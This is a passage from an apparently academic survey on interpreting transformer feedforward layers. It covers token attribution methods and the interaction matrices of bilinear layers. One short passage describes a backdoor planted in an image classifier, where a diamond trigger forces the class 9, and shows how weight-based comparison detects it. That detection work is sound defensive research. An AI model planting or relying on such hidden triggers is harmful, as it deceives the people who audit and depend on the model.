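The three-fact layer is a small example of the same problem. Its first neuron computes $x_1^2$, which is 0.64 for both Oslo and Cairo, and its outgoing vector points equally towards Norway and Egypt, so no sensible label fits it. The second neuron is $0.48$ for Oslo and $-0.48$ for Cairo, which distinguishes the two cities, but its outgoing vector points equally towards Norway and Italy. For Oslo it leaves those two answers tied, and the first neuron breaks the tie in favour of Norway. The selector neurons of Ravfogel and colleagues are just as hard to label, since each one responds to every subject whose birthplace code has a 1 in some position, and those subjects may have nothing else in common. Yet both layers have complete and simple explanations, one as three stored facts and the other as a switch.

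The objection therefore holds against reading a layer one key at a time, at least until someone shows that the keys of trained models are easier to interpret than these. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends their interpretability. The objection doesn't apply to the scores themselves. The layer computes $f(x\cdot K_m)$, and removing neuron $m$ changes the layer's output by exactly $f(x\cdot K_m)V_m$, whether or not anyone can interpret the key.

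## Tracing the influence of other tokens through a feedforward layer

Attention has already mixed information from other tokens into the vector that a feedforward layer receives, so the layer can change how much each of those tokens affects the output. To trace a prediction back to the input words, an analyst has to follow each token's contribution through the layer's nonlinearity, and there are several defensible ways to do this.

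### How a position-wise layer reweights tokens

Take the three-token example again, with its two layers in sequence. With the attention weights held fixed, the feedforward layer's input at $C$ is a sum with one part for each token, and $C$'s part includes its own vector:

$$(1.58,\,1.84) = \underbrace{(0.16,\,0)}_{\text{from }A} + \underbrace{(0,\,0.42)}_{\text{from }B} + \underbrace{(1.42,\,1.42)}_{\text{from }C}.$$

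Neuron 1 has the incoming weights $(2,-1)$, so the three parts add 0.31, $-0.42$ and 1.42 to its score. The total, 1.31, is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. If $B$ changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,3)$, its part of the score becomes $-2.53$, the total drops to $-1.33$, and the neuron outputs zero. The neuron then passes on nothing from $A$ or $C$ either, although neither token has changed.

The layer's weights can also change the relative sizes of the tokens' contributions when every neuron stays active. In the original example, $B$'s part of the input is 2.7 times as long as $A$'s. After the layer's two neurons, $B$'s part is only 1.7 times as long as $A$'s, because the incoming weights of neuron 1 stretch vectors along the direction of $A$'s contribution.

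That second comparison was easy because both neurons were active, and an active ReLU is linear. In general, an analyst can't find each token's share by applying the nonlinearity to its part alone. If $z_j$ is token $j$'s part of a neuron's score, then usually

$$f\Big(\sum_j z_j\Big) \neq \sum_j f(z_j).$$

For neuron 1 in the original example, applying ReLU to the three parts separately and adding the results gives $0.31 + 0 + 1.42 = 1.73$, but the neuron's output is 1.31. Dividing the output among the tokens therefore requires another rule.

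### One neuron and several attributions

Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two tokens and $-1$ is a bias. When $a = b = 1$, the output is 1, but either token alone would produce $\text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$.

Leave-one-out attribution sets one contribution to zero and records how much the output drops. Removing either token lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each token gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the output. Gradient times input multiplies each contribution by the derivative of the output with respect to it. The neuron is active, so both derivatives are 1, and each token again gets a credit of 1.

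Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, the credit for contribution $x_j$ is

$$\text{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(t\,x)\; dt .$$

A fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the neuron's score is $2t - 1$. The score is negative for the first half of the path, where the derivative is 0, and positive for the second half, where the derivative is 1. Each token therefore gets a credit of 0.5. The credits always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input, a property called completeness.

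The credits change if the analyst counts the bias as a third contributor that moves from 0 to $-1$ along with the tokens. The score on the path is then $t + t - t = t$, which is positive for every $t > 0$. Integrated gradients now gives 1 to each token and $-1$ to the bias, and these credits also add up to 1.

The methods disagree because the output depends entirely on the two tokens occurring together. The interaction term measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

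$$f(a,b) - f(a,0) - f(0,b) + f(0,0) = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1.$$

Each token's separate effect is zero. Leave-one-out credits each token with the whole interaction, so it counts the interaction twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. It splits the interaction equally and agrees here with the first result from integrated gradients.

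The right way to divide a neuron's response among tokens depends on what the analyst wants to know, since the neuron itself doesn't determine it. Leave-one-out estimates what would happen without a given token. If the analyst instead wants each token's share of a total, the method must satisfy completeness, meaning that the shares add up to the total, and it needs a convention for dividing the tokens' joint effects.

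### Attention maps that include the feedforward layer

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients to extend a token-to-token map through the feedforward layer. The method has four steps.

1. Split the vector that enters the feedforward layer at position $i$ into one part for each token $j$. The part from $j$ is its attention weight times its transformed value vector, plus the token's own vector when $j = i$. Normalization divides the whole vector by one number, so the method divides every part by that same number.
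2. Multiply each part by the incoming weights, so that every neuron's score becomes a sum over tokens plus a bias.
3. Apply integrated gradients from zero at each neuron's activation function, with the bias as an extra contributor.
4. Multiply each token's share of the activations by the outgoing weights. This gives a vector for every pair $(i,j)$, and its length is the entry in the map.

The map can also include the residual connection and normalization that follow the layer, treated as in step 1. Comparing the maps before and after a component shows how much the component changed the balance between tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this change as $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the entries of the two maps. A value of 0 means the component left the order of the entries unchanged.

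They studied eleven masked language models, which fill in missing words, and two causal ones, which predict the next word. The masked models were nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa. The causal models were GPT-2 and OPT, both with under 130 million parameters. Averaged over layers, the feedforward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalization changed it more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feedforward network had its largest effects in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2.

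To see which words the layer linked more strongly, the group subtracted the earlier map from the later one and ranked pairs of tokens by the increase. Many of the top pairs formed a single word or a fixed expression. In the first layer of BERT, they included "soap" and "opera", and "outer" and "space". The third layer of GPT-2 strengthened the contribution of "rather" to "than". In BERT's eleventh layer, most of the top pairs were two occurrences of the same word, such as "highway". The increases correlated only weakly with how often two words occur together (0.06 to 0.14), so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain them.

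One researcher sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer into categories that the group had chosen after looking at highly ranked pairs. But the group also compared the results with random pairs and random neighbours, which makes the early-layer pattern more credible. The later layers of GPT-2 are harder to interpret, with top pairs such as "33" and "density" or "answered" and "therefore".

The residual connection and layer normalization that followed the feedforward network cancelled much of its effect on the map. In most layers, the residual connection added back a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, which pulled the map towards its earlier state. Layer normalization then shrank a few coordinates in which the network's output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates that normalization shrank most, the network's effect on the map fell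 from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. They interpret this as redundancy in the transformer. It also points to a weakness of measuring contributions by length, because a few large coordinates can dominate a vector's length even if the next component mostly removes them. Part of the measured effect may therefore never have affected the model's later computation.

### Two methods that agree at the activation

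*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) also splits each vector by token, but it carries the parts through every layer and through the final classifier. It was applied to BERT models trained to classify text, for instance as positive or negative. Each token receives a positive or negative credit for each category, and the credits for a category add up to the classifier's score for it. The method's treatment of the nonlinearity looks cruder. At each neuron, it replaces the activation function $f$ with a line through the origin with slope $f(S)/S$, where $S$ is the neuron's total score, so each part $z_j$ becomes $z_j f(S)/S$.

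Kobayashi and colleagues call this a coarse linear approximation and describe their own split as free of approximation. But a short calculation shows that the two rules are identical at the activation. With the bias among the contributors and $f(0)=0$, the path from zero passes through the scores $tS$, so

$$\text{IG}_j = z_j\int_0^1 f'(tS)\,dt = z_j\,\frac{f(S)}{S}.$$

The methods still differ in how they handle the bias and in what they do afterwards. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as a separate contributor. Modarressi and colleagues either drop it or divide it among the tokens, giving more to a token whose part has a larger absolute dot product with the bias. Kobayashi and colleagues evaluated the integral numerically and warned that their method would need a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The formula reduces this computation by replacing each integral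 with one division, although the analyst still has to compute a vector for every pair of tokens.

Modarressi and colleagues tested their credits by masking the tokens with the highest ones and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. On a sentiment benchmark, it fell to 40.8% on average over different masking rates, against 57.7% for ALTI, the best earlier method that decomposed vectors, and 64.5% for integrated gradients applied to the whole model. Leaving the feedforward layers out of the calculation made the ranking of tokens significantly worse, which is direct evidence that following contributions through those layers improves the ranking, at least in BERT.

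The comparison with integrated gradients is less clear, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced that method's result for each token to a length, which discards the sign. Masking tokens that support a prediction should lower accuracy more than masking tokens that matter in either direction. In their ablation, removing the classifier from the calculation, and with it the signs, hurt the results more than removing the feedforward layers. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) has since used their method to shorten prompts for large language models, but it still computes the credits on BERT-type models.

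### An exact linear map for a single input

For SiLU (also known as Swish), an activation function used in current models, the slope $f(S)/S$ equals $\sigma(S)$, a factor between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. Multiplying each part of the score by this slope therefore freezes the gate at its value for this input.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to entire models. Attention becomes linear once its weights are frozen, normalization becomes linear once its divisor is frozen, and a feedforward layer becomes linear once its gates are frozen. The whole computation for one text then reduces to a matrix for each token:

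$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because software can compute them by taking derivatives while treating the frozen factors as constants. On Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The ordinary Jacobian, which lets the gates vary, did not. Multiplying it by the input recovers the output only if scaling the input scales the output by the same amount. That holds for a ReLU layer without biases but not for Swish.

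The map is exact only for the input that produced it, and Golden notes that it would be very different for a nearby input. Exact reconstruction is also a weak test of an explanation. For a single input vector $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ sends $x$ to $y$ but contains no information about how the model computed $y$. The frozen-gate map is more meaningful because it consists of the model's own operations, but we can't tell that from the size of the error. Golden also used maps computed for "The Golden Gate" to alter how models continued unrelated sentences, and the continuations then mentioned the bridge. This is better evidence because it uses the maps on new inputs, but the paper presents it as a pilot with one example for each of three models.

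In a gated layer, there is also more than one way to choose what to freeze. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies $\text{SiLU}(x\cdot G_m)$ by $x\cdot U_m$. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, froze the SiLU factor and let the other vary. Suppose one token contributes 1 to $x\cdot G_m$ and nothing to $x\cdot U_m$, while a second token contributes 1 to $x\cdot U_m$ and nothing to $x\cdot G_m$. The neuron's activation is $\text{SiLU}(1)\times 1 = 0.73$. Freezing the SiLU factor attributes all 0.73 to the second token, while freezing $\sigma(x\cdot G_m)$ and $x\cdot U_m$ attributes all of it to the first. Both choices reproduce the activation exactly. Integrated gradients from zero attributes 0.40 to the first token and 0.33 to the second, which no longer matches either kind of freezing.

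Freezing a gate hides the influence of any token that affects the output only by opening or closing that gate. Freezing attention weights causes the same problem. In an induction head, the information that determines which position to attend to acts through the attention weights, so a map that freezes them leaves that information out.

### Tests on newer language models

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the attention weights and neuron activations, but divides each neuron's output differently. It applies a softmax to the parts $z_j$ of the neuron's score, turning them into positive shares that add up to one. Each token then receives its share of the neuron's output vector.

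The table applies several rules to the neuron $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. In the right-hand column, $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, so the output is still 1, but the second token now lowers the sum inside the ReLU.

| Rule | Credits when $a=1$, $b=1$ | Credits when $a=3$, $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, bias not a contributor | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
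| Integrated gradients, bias as a contributor | 1, 1, bias −1 | 3, −1, bias −1 |
| DecompX, bias divided among tokens | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.25, −1.25 |
| DePass | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02 |

The last four rules always account for the whole output, so completeness doesn't distinguish them. A drawback of the softmax is that its shares are never negative, so a token that nearly switched a neuron off still gets a small positive share of the neuron's output.

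Hong and colleagues nevertheless report good results on whole models. On Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens with the highest credits reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking the tokens ranked highest by gradient-based and attention-based methods. When they kept only the top tokens instead, all the methods did about equally well.

Hong and colleagues also gave models questions together with false information and tried to find the misleading tokens. They trained a linear probe to detect untruthful internal states, used DePass to trace the probe's output back to the input, and masked the tokens most responsible. With Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the CounterFact benchmark, accuracy was 61% without the false information, 3% with it and 59% after masking. An earlier method, which applies the probe to each token's own vector, restored accuracy only to 16%. DePass did better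 in ten of twelve comparisons across six models of up to 70 billion parameters. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where the smaller model's accuracy was 52% with DePass and 60% with the earlier method.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary derivatives. It scores token $t$ by $\lVert v^{\top}J_t\rVert$, where $J_t$ is the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to the token's embedding and $v$ is a direction the analyst chooses. One choice of $v$ measures influence on a particular next word. Another, the Fisher Scope, uses the direction in which a small change would most alter the whole predicted distribution. A third, the Temperature Scope, measures influence on the model's confidence. These derivatives include a token's effect on gates and attention weights, which frozen maps omit, but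 they describe only small changes. A firmly closed gate has a derivative near zero, even if a large change to one token would open it.

In token-removal tests on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These experiments, like those of Hong and colleagues, test methods on whole models. A method could do well because of how it handles attention, so the results are weak evidence about how it handles feedforward layers. The ablation on BERT by Modarressi and colleagues is more direct evidence about that.

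### Scoring pairs of tokens together

Every method so far gives a credit to one token at a time, and so has to divide up whatever the tokens did jointly. An analyst can instead report the joint effect itself. For tokens $j$ and $k$ and a neuron with activation $f$, let $r$ be the rest of the neuron's score. The interaction is

$$I_{jk} = f(z_j + z_k + r) - f(z_j + r) - f(z_k + r) + f(r).$$

In the three-token example with $B = (0,3)$, the parts of neuron 1's score at $C$ are 0.08 from $A$, $-2.53$ from $B$ and 1.11 from $C$. The interaction between $B$ and $C$ is $0 - 1.20 - 0 + 0.08 \approx -1.11$, which exactly cancels what $C$ would have contributed without $B$. Giving $C$ a single credit of zero would hide that $B$ had suppressed $C$'s contribution. Interactions between feature directions within one vector, which come next, don't depend on where each part came from.

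Second derivatives take less compute, but they can miss interactions entirely. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is linear around $a=b=1$, so its mixed second derivative there is zero, although the interaction between the two tokens is 1. Smooth functions such as SiLU have nonzero second derivatives, but these still describe only small changes around the current input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-order sensitivity to its scores on the grounds that first derivatives fail to capture nonlinear effects. It does this to improve each token's score rather than to score pairs of tokens.

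The Fisher Scope comes from a second-order formula too. For small changes $\delta_s$ and $\delta_t$ to two tokens, the shift in the predicted distribution contains the term $\delta_s^{\top}J_s^{\top}F J_t\,\delta_t$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the distribution is to the final vector. Liu and colleagues use only the case $s=t$. The terms with $s \neq t$ would give each pair a score for whether the two tokens shift the prediction in the same direction. This score can be large even in a purely linear model, where no two tokens interact in the sense of $I_{jk}$.

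Crediting single tokens takes less computation than crediting pairs or larger groups, which is one reason to prefer it. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs at a single target position, and pairs don't capture every joint effect, because a neuron may need three or more tokens to become active. Exact Shapley values take every combination of tokens into account, so the computation grows quickly with input length. When Kobayashi and colleagues used them in place of integrated gradients on the smallest BERT model, an input of 15 tokens took more than 15 minutes, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients. The two methods found similar changes in the token maps on ten short inputs, so the choice between them may matter less in practice than single-neuron examples suggest.

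### Whether the token map is native

The analyst constructs a token map that includes the feedforward layer, whereas the model itself computes the table of attention weights. In the original three-token example, the layer receives the vector $(1.58, 1.84)$ at position $C$. Suppose that in another text $A$ contributed $(0, 0.42)$ and $B$ contributed $(0.16, 0)$, the reverse of what they contribute here. The vector, every neuron's score and the layer's output would be the same, but the credits for $A$ and $B$ would be swapped. Anything the layer computes depends only on its input, so it can't be computing these credits.

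The interaction scores fail the same test, since they also depend on how the input is divided into contributions. They do reflect the layer's nonlinearity, which determines how two contributions combine. But the layer applies that nonlinearity to the sum of the contributions, and the sum doesn't identify which token supplied what.

Constructed maps differ in how much they depend on the analyst's choices. Two researchers who use different rules for dividing a neuron's output can get different maps from the same model and text, even if both maps account for the output exactly. A leave-one-out effect is also constructed, because the model never runs the altered computation on its own, but two researchers who remove the same contribution and replace it with the same thing will get the same number.

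## Pairwise interactions between features in bilinear and gated layers

The vector that a feedforward layer receives usually represents several features at once. The layer may respond to two features together in a way it doesn't to either alone. This pairwise structure is between directions in a single vector, not between tokens. For a bilinear layer, an analyst can compute all of it from the weights.

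### The interaction matrix

Neuron $m$ of a bilinear layer computes the product $(G_m\cdot x)(U_m\cdot x)$ and multiplies its outgoing vector $V_m$ by the result. Suppose an analyst cares about one output direction $w$, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular word. With vectors as columns, the layer's output along $w$ is

$$w\cdot\text{FF}(x) = \sum_m (w\cdot V_m)(G_m\cdot x)(U_m\cdot x) = x^{\top}Qx, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_m (w\cdot V_m)\big(G_mU_m^{\top} + U_mG_m^{\top}\big).$$

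The matrix $Q$ is called the interaction matrix for $w$. It is symmetric because the formula averages each product $G_mU_m^{\top}$ with its transpose. The averaging does not change $x^{\top}Qx$, because the same $x$ appears on both sides of $Q$ and $x_1x_2 = x_2x_1$. In attention, by contrast, the score compares two different tokens, so the asymmetric part of its matrix affects the result.

If $x$ contains feature $a$ at strength $\alpha$ and feature $b$ at strength $\beta$, their joint effect on the output is $2\alpha\beta\, a^{\top}Qb$. This holds whatever else $x$ contains.

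A symmetric matrix also has an eigendecomposition. There are perpendicular unit vectors $v_i$ (eigenvectors) and real numbers $\lambda_i$ (eigenvalues) such that

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

Each term involves only one direction, so there are no cross-terms. An analyst can study the directions with the largest $|\lambda_i|$.

The smallest example is one neuron that multiplies two coordinates, with $G=(1,0)$, $U=(0,1)$ and output $x_1x_2$. Then

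$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0.5 along $(1,1)$ and $-0.5$ along $(1,-1)$. The zeros on the diagonal show that neither coordinate has any effect alone. The eigenvectors show that the output is positive when the coordinates have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. An input of $(1,0)$ lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, so it activates both equally and they cancel. Because each term is a square, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the same output, and the sign of an eigenvector carries no information.

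The negative eigenvalue means that $Q$ is not a kernel in the strict sense, which requires $x^{\top}Qx\ge 0$ for every $x$. The input $(1,-1)$, for example, gives $-1$. So $a^{\top}Qb$ measures how two features interact and shouldn't be read as how similar they are. Negative eigenvalues are still useful because they identify inputs that push the output down along $w$.

The bilinear layer that stored three capital cities shows a strength and a limitation of this method. None of its three neurons had a sensible label. For the output direction of Norway, however, the interaction matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 1, and its eigenvector is $(0.8,0.6)$, which is the vector for Oslo. For Italy, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and $-0.8$, along $(0.32,0.95)$ and $(0.95,-0.32)$, and neither direction matches a city's vector. The output along Italy is the squared match with Rome minus the squared match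 with Cairo. The decomposition can't return those two cities' vectors because they aren't perpendicular, and eigenvectors have to be.

### A theoretical note and its first experiments

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed bilinear layers as easier to interpret than standard ones. The note has no experiments and argues from how input features combine in each type of layer. In a linear layer, each feature contributes independently, while the output of a bilinear layer is a sum over pairs of features. In a standard layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. For example, in the neuron $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, changing $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects, but this interaction disappears if a third feature adds 1 inside the ReLU.

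Sharkey also used the quadratic form to add feedforward layers to Elhage and colleagues' path-by-path expansion of attention-only models. In a one-layer transformer, the expansion has separate terms that pair a token's embedding with itself, the embedding with an attention head's output, and one head's output with another's. He hoped that a fairly small set of interacting features might explain how a layer constructs a much larger set of output features, though he called this part of the note speculative.

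*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an initial demonstration, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues then ran the main experiments in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They first trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed an interaction matrix for each digit's output.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues had a noticeable size. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, at two different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least. Keeping only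 a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

The clean pictures depended on adding noise to the training images. Without it, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues treat this as a use for the method, because it lets researchers detect overfitting from the weights alone. They also built image masks from the eigenvectors without running the model. Adding these masks to test images caused more errors than adding randomly scrambled versions, so the classifier depends on the directions the eigenvectors describe.

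In another test, where the correct answer was known, the group trained a classifier to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the target picture. This result is encouraging, but the task was favourable because a squared match gives the same response to a pattern and its negative, as the labels required. The model also needed bias terms to learn a threshold. Biases add linear and constant terms to the output, and an analyst can include them in $Q$ by appending a constant 1 to the input.

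### Feature interactions in small language models

The middle layers of deep language models have no obvious list of output directions to use for $w$. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Training the autoencoders requires a dataset, while the rest of the method needs only the model's weights.

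Pearce and colleagues' most detailed example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature responds to negation words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". In its interaction matrix, input features for negation interact strongly with input features that promote negative words, but neither group has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, which makes it a larger version of the $x_1x_2$ neuron. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the positive eigenvector's contribution larger than the negative one's. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or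 0.76 at large values.

They also made a broader measurement on this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. For each output feature, they compared its activation with an approximation from the top eigenvectors, using only the inputs on which the feature was active. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. That is impressive for two directions out of hundreds, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so each feature's strength also depends a good deal on the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

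The result also depended on the autoencoder. The group trained five autoencoders on one layer, keeping the layer's weights fixed and training each autoencoder for twice as long as the last. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while standard measures of the autoencoders' quality barely changed. Longer training may have found the output directions that the layer uses, as Pearce and colleagues suggest when they describe a hidden transition near convergence. Whether an interaction matrix is simple depends on both the layer and the output direction, so an analyst who picks a poor direction may conclude that the layer is more complicated than it is.

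### The cost of removing the nonlinearity

These results would matter more if large models used bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues compared language models with about 30 million parameters that differed only in the feedforward layer.

| Training budget | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

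SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, so the difference nearly vanished at equal training time. According to Sharkey, Shazeer's original comparison, which also found bilinear layers competitive, used models of about 120 million parameters. The models in both comparisons are tiny by present standards, and a small disadvantage in data efficiency might be a serious drawback in a model with a thousand times as many parameters.

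*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default in deployed models. Pearce and colleagues made the layers of one existing model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), bilinear by fine-tuning it, so the 2026 paper's conclusion that anyone who wants a bilinear layer must train a model from scratch is too strong. TinyLlama's activation function is $g\,\sigma(\beta g)$ with $\beta=1$, which becomes the linear function $g/2$ at $\beta=0$. They lowered $\beta$ gradually from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of text, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. Fine-tuning changes the model, though, so an interaction found in the converted version may not exist in the original.

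Later work has extended the mathematics of bilinear layers more than the scale of the models studied. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies bilinear maps to autoencoders. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights of two bilinear models to measure how similar they are as functions. In one experiment, they gave an image classifier a backdoor that made it classify images stamped with a small black diamond as a 9, which worked 96% of the time. Comparing the model's outputs on ordinary images before and after the change barely revealed the backdoor, with a difference score of 0.09. The weight-based measure gave 0.24 for the whole model and 0.43 for the output for 9, which pointed to the class under attack. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave a higher score, 0.62, but an auditor would need to know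 about the diamond in advance. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not apply to most state-of-the-art architectures. Their largest reported test used a two-layer language model built from attention layers.

### How close gated neurons come to being bilinear

In a SwiGLU layer, neuron $m$ computes $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g = G_m\cdot x$ is the gate value and $u = U_m\cdot x$ is the up value, named for the projection that maps the residual stream up to the wider hidden layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is mainly about whether learned sparse features improve on neurons, but it also shows that a SwiGLU neuron is approximately bilinear when it is highly active. The derivation has three steps.

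1. When $g$ is large and positive, $\text{SiLU}(g)\approx g$ and its slope is about 1, so the activation is approximately $gu$.
2. The gradient of the activation with respect to $x$ is then approximately $u\,G_m + g\,U_m$. This is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises the activation fastest.
3. If $u$ is close to $g$, the gradient points along $U_m+G_m$. If $u$ is close to $-g$, it points along $U_m-G_m$.

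Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders, and treat each neuron as two features. One has input direction $U_m+G_m$ and output direction $V_m$. The other has input direction $U_m-G_m$ and output direction $-V_m$, because the neuron's activation there is negative. If $G_m$ and $U_m$ have equal length, the eigenvectors of a single bilinear neuron's interaction matrix lie along these same two directions, just as those of $x_1x_2$ lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

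In the surveyed models, $G_m$ and $U_m$ were roughly perpendicular. Strong activations nearly always had a positive gate, and $u$ was positive about as often as it was negative. Among 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average input direction at high activation roughly matched the prediction. But individual inputs can depart from the average. If $G_m$ and $U_m$ are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient at $g=6$ and $u=1$ is about 35 degrees away from $U_m+G_m$, because the neuron is much more sensitive to $u$ than to $g$ at that point.

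The table compares a bilinear neuron with a SwiGLU neuron that has the same weights.

| Gate value $g$ | Up value $u$ | Bilinear activation | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8.57 |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | −8.57 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 0.43 |

The approximation is good in the first two rows but bad in the last, because a bilinear neuron responds equally to an input and its opposite, while a SwiGLU neuron with a strongly negative gate outputs nearly zero. In the fourth row, the SwiGLU neuron behaves like a bilinear one at half strength, since $\text{SiLU}(g)\approx g/2$ near zero. Between these ranges the strength changes with $g$, so no single bilinear neuron fits every range.

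The third row shows a problem with summarizing a neuron by one direction. The inputs in the first and third rows have the same dot product with $U_m+G_m$, because $3+3 = 6+0$, but the activation is 8.57 for the first and 0 for the third. The activation is large only when both $g$ and $u$ are large. The neuron's effective direction describes a typical strong input well but leaves out this requirement, which is the pairwise part of the computation.

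Most activations are also weak. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the distribution of activations peaks sharply at zero with long tails on both sides, and they limit their conclusions to the tails. A layer's output sums the contributions of all its neurons, including many whose gates are partly or almost completely closed. Replacing every SiLU with the identity would therefore approximate the layer poorly, even if it worked for the most active neurons.

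### Whether the interactions are native

A bilinear layer computes the products $(G_m\cdot x)(U_m\cdot x)$ in its forward pass, so pairwise interactions are native to it. The entries of $Q$ regroup those products exactly, and removing one pair's contribution from the sum changes the output by exactly that amount. Unlike token maps, these entries don't depend on how an analyst divides $x$ among earlier tokens.

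Another advantage of interaction matrices over neurons is that they depend only on the function the layer computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric interaction matrices agree for every output direction. Different sets of neurons can produce the same matrices, so a neuron may reflect an accident of training that doesn't affect what the layer computes. The analyst still chooses the output direction $w$ and the input features used to describe $Q$, so the labels put on the interactions are less intrinsic to the layer than the interactions themselves. Eigenvectors are one choice of input directions, but Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning.

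With a nonlinearity, the matrix is no longer fixed. Writing $S_m$ for $\tfrac12(G_mU_m^{\top}+U_mG_m^{\top})$, the closest equivalents are as follows.

| Layer | Interaction matrix for output direction $w$ | Inputs for which it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | $\sum_m (w\cdot V_m)\,S_m$ | all |
| ReGLU | the same sum over neurons with $G_m\cdot x>0$ | all that open the same gates |
| SwiGLU | $\sum_m (w\cdot V_m)\,\sigma(G_m\cdot x)\,S_m$ | the one that set the gates |
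| ReLU, no gate | a fitted quadratic | none in general |

The SwiGLU entry holds each factor $\sigma(G_m\cdot x)$ at its value for one input, so it has the same weakness as the frozen-gate maps of whole models.

A plain ReLU layer doesn't multiply projections at all. Its features interact only when neurons switch on or off, which second derivatives can't detect.

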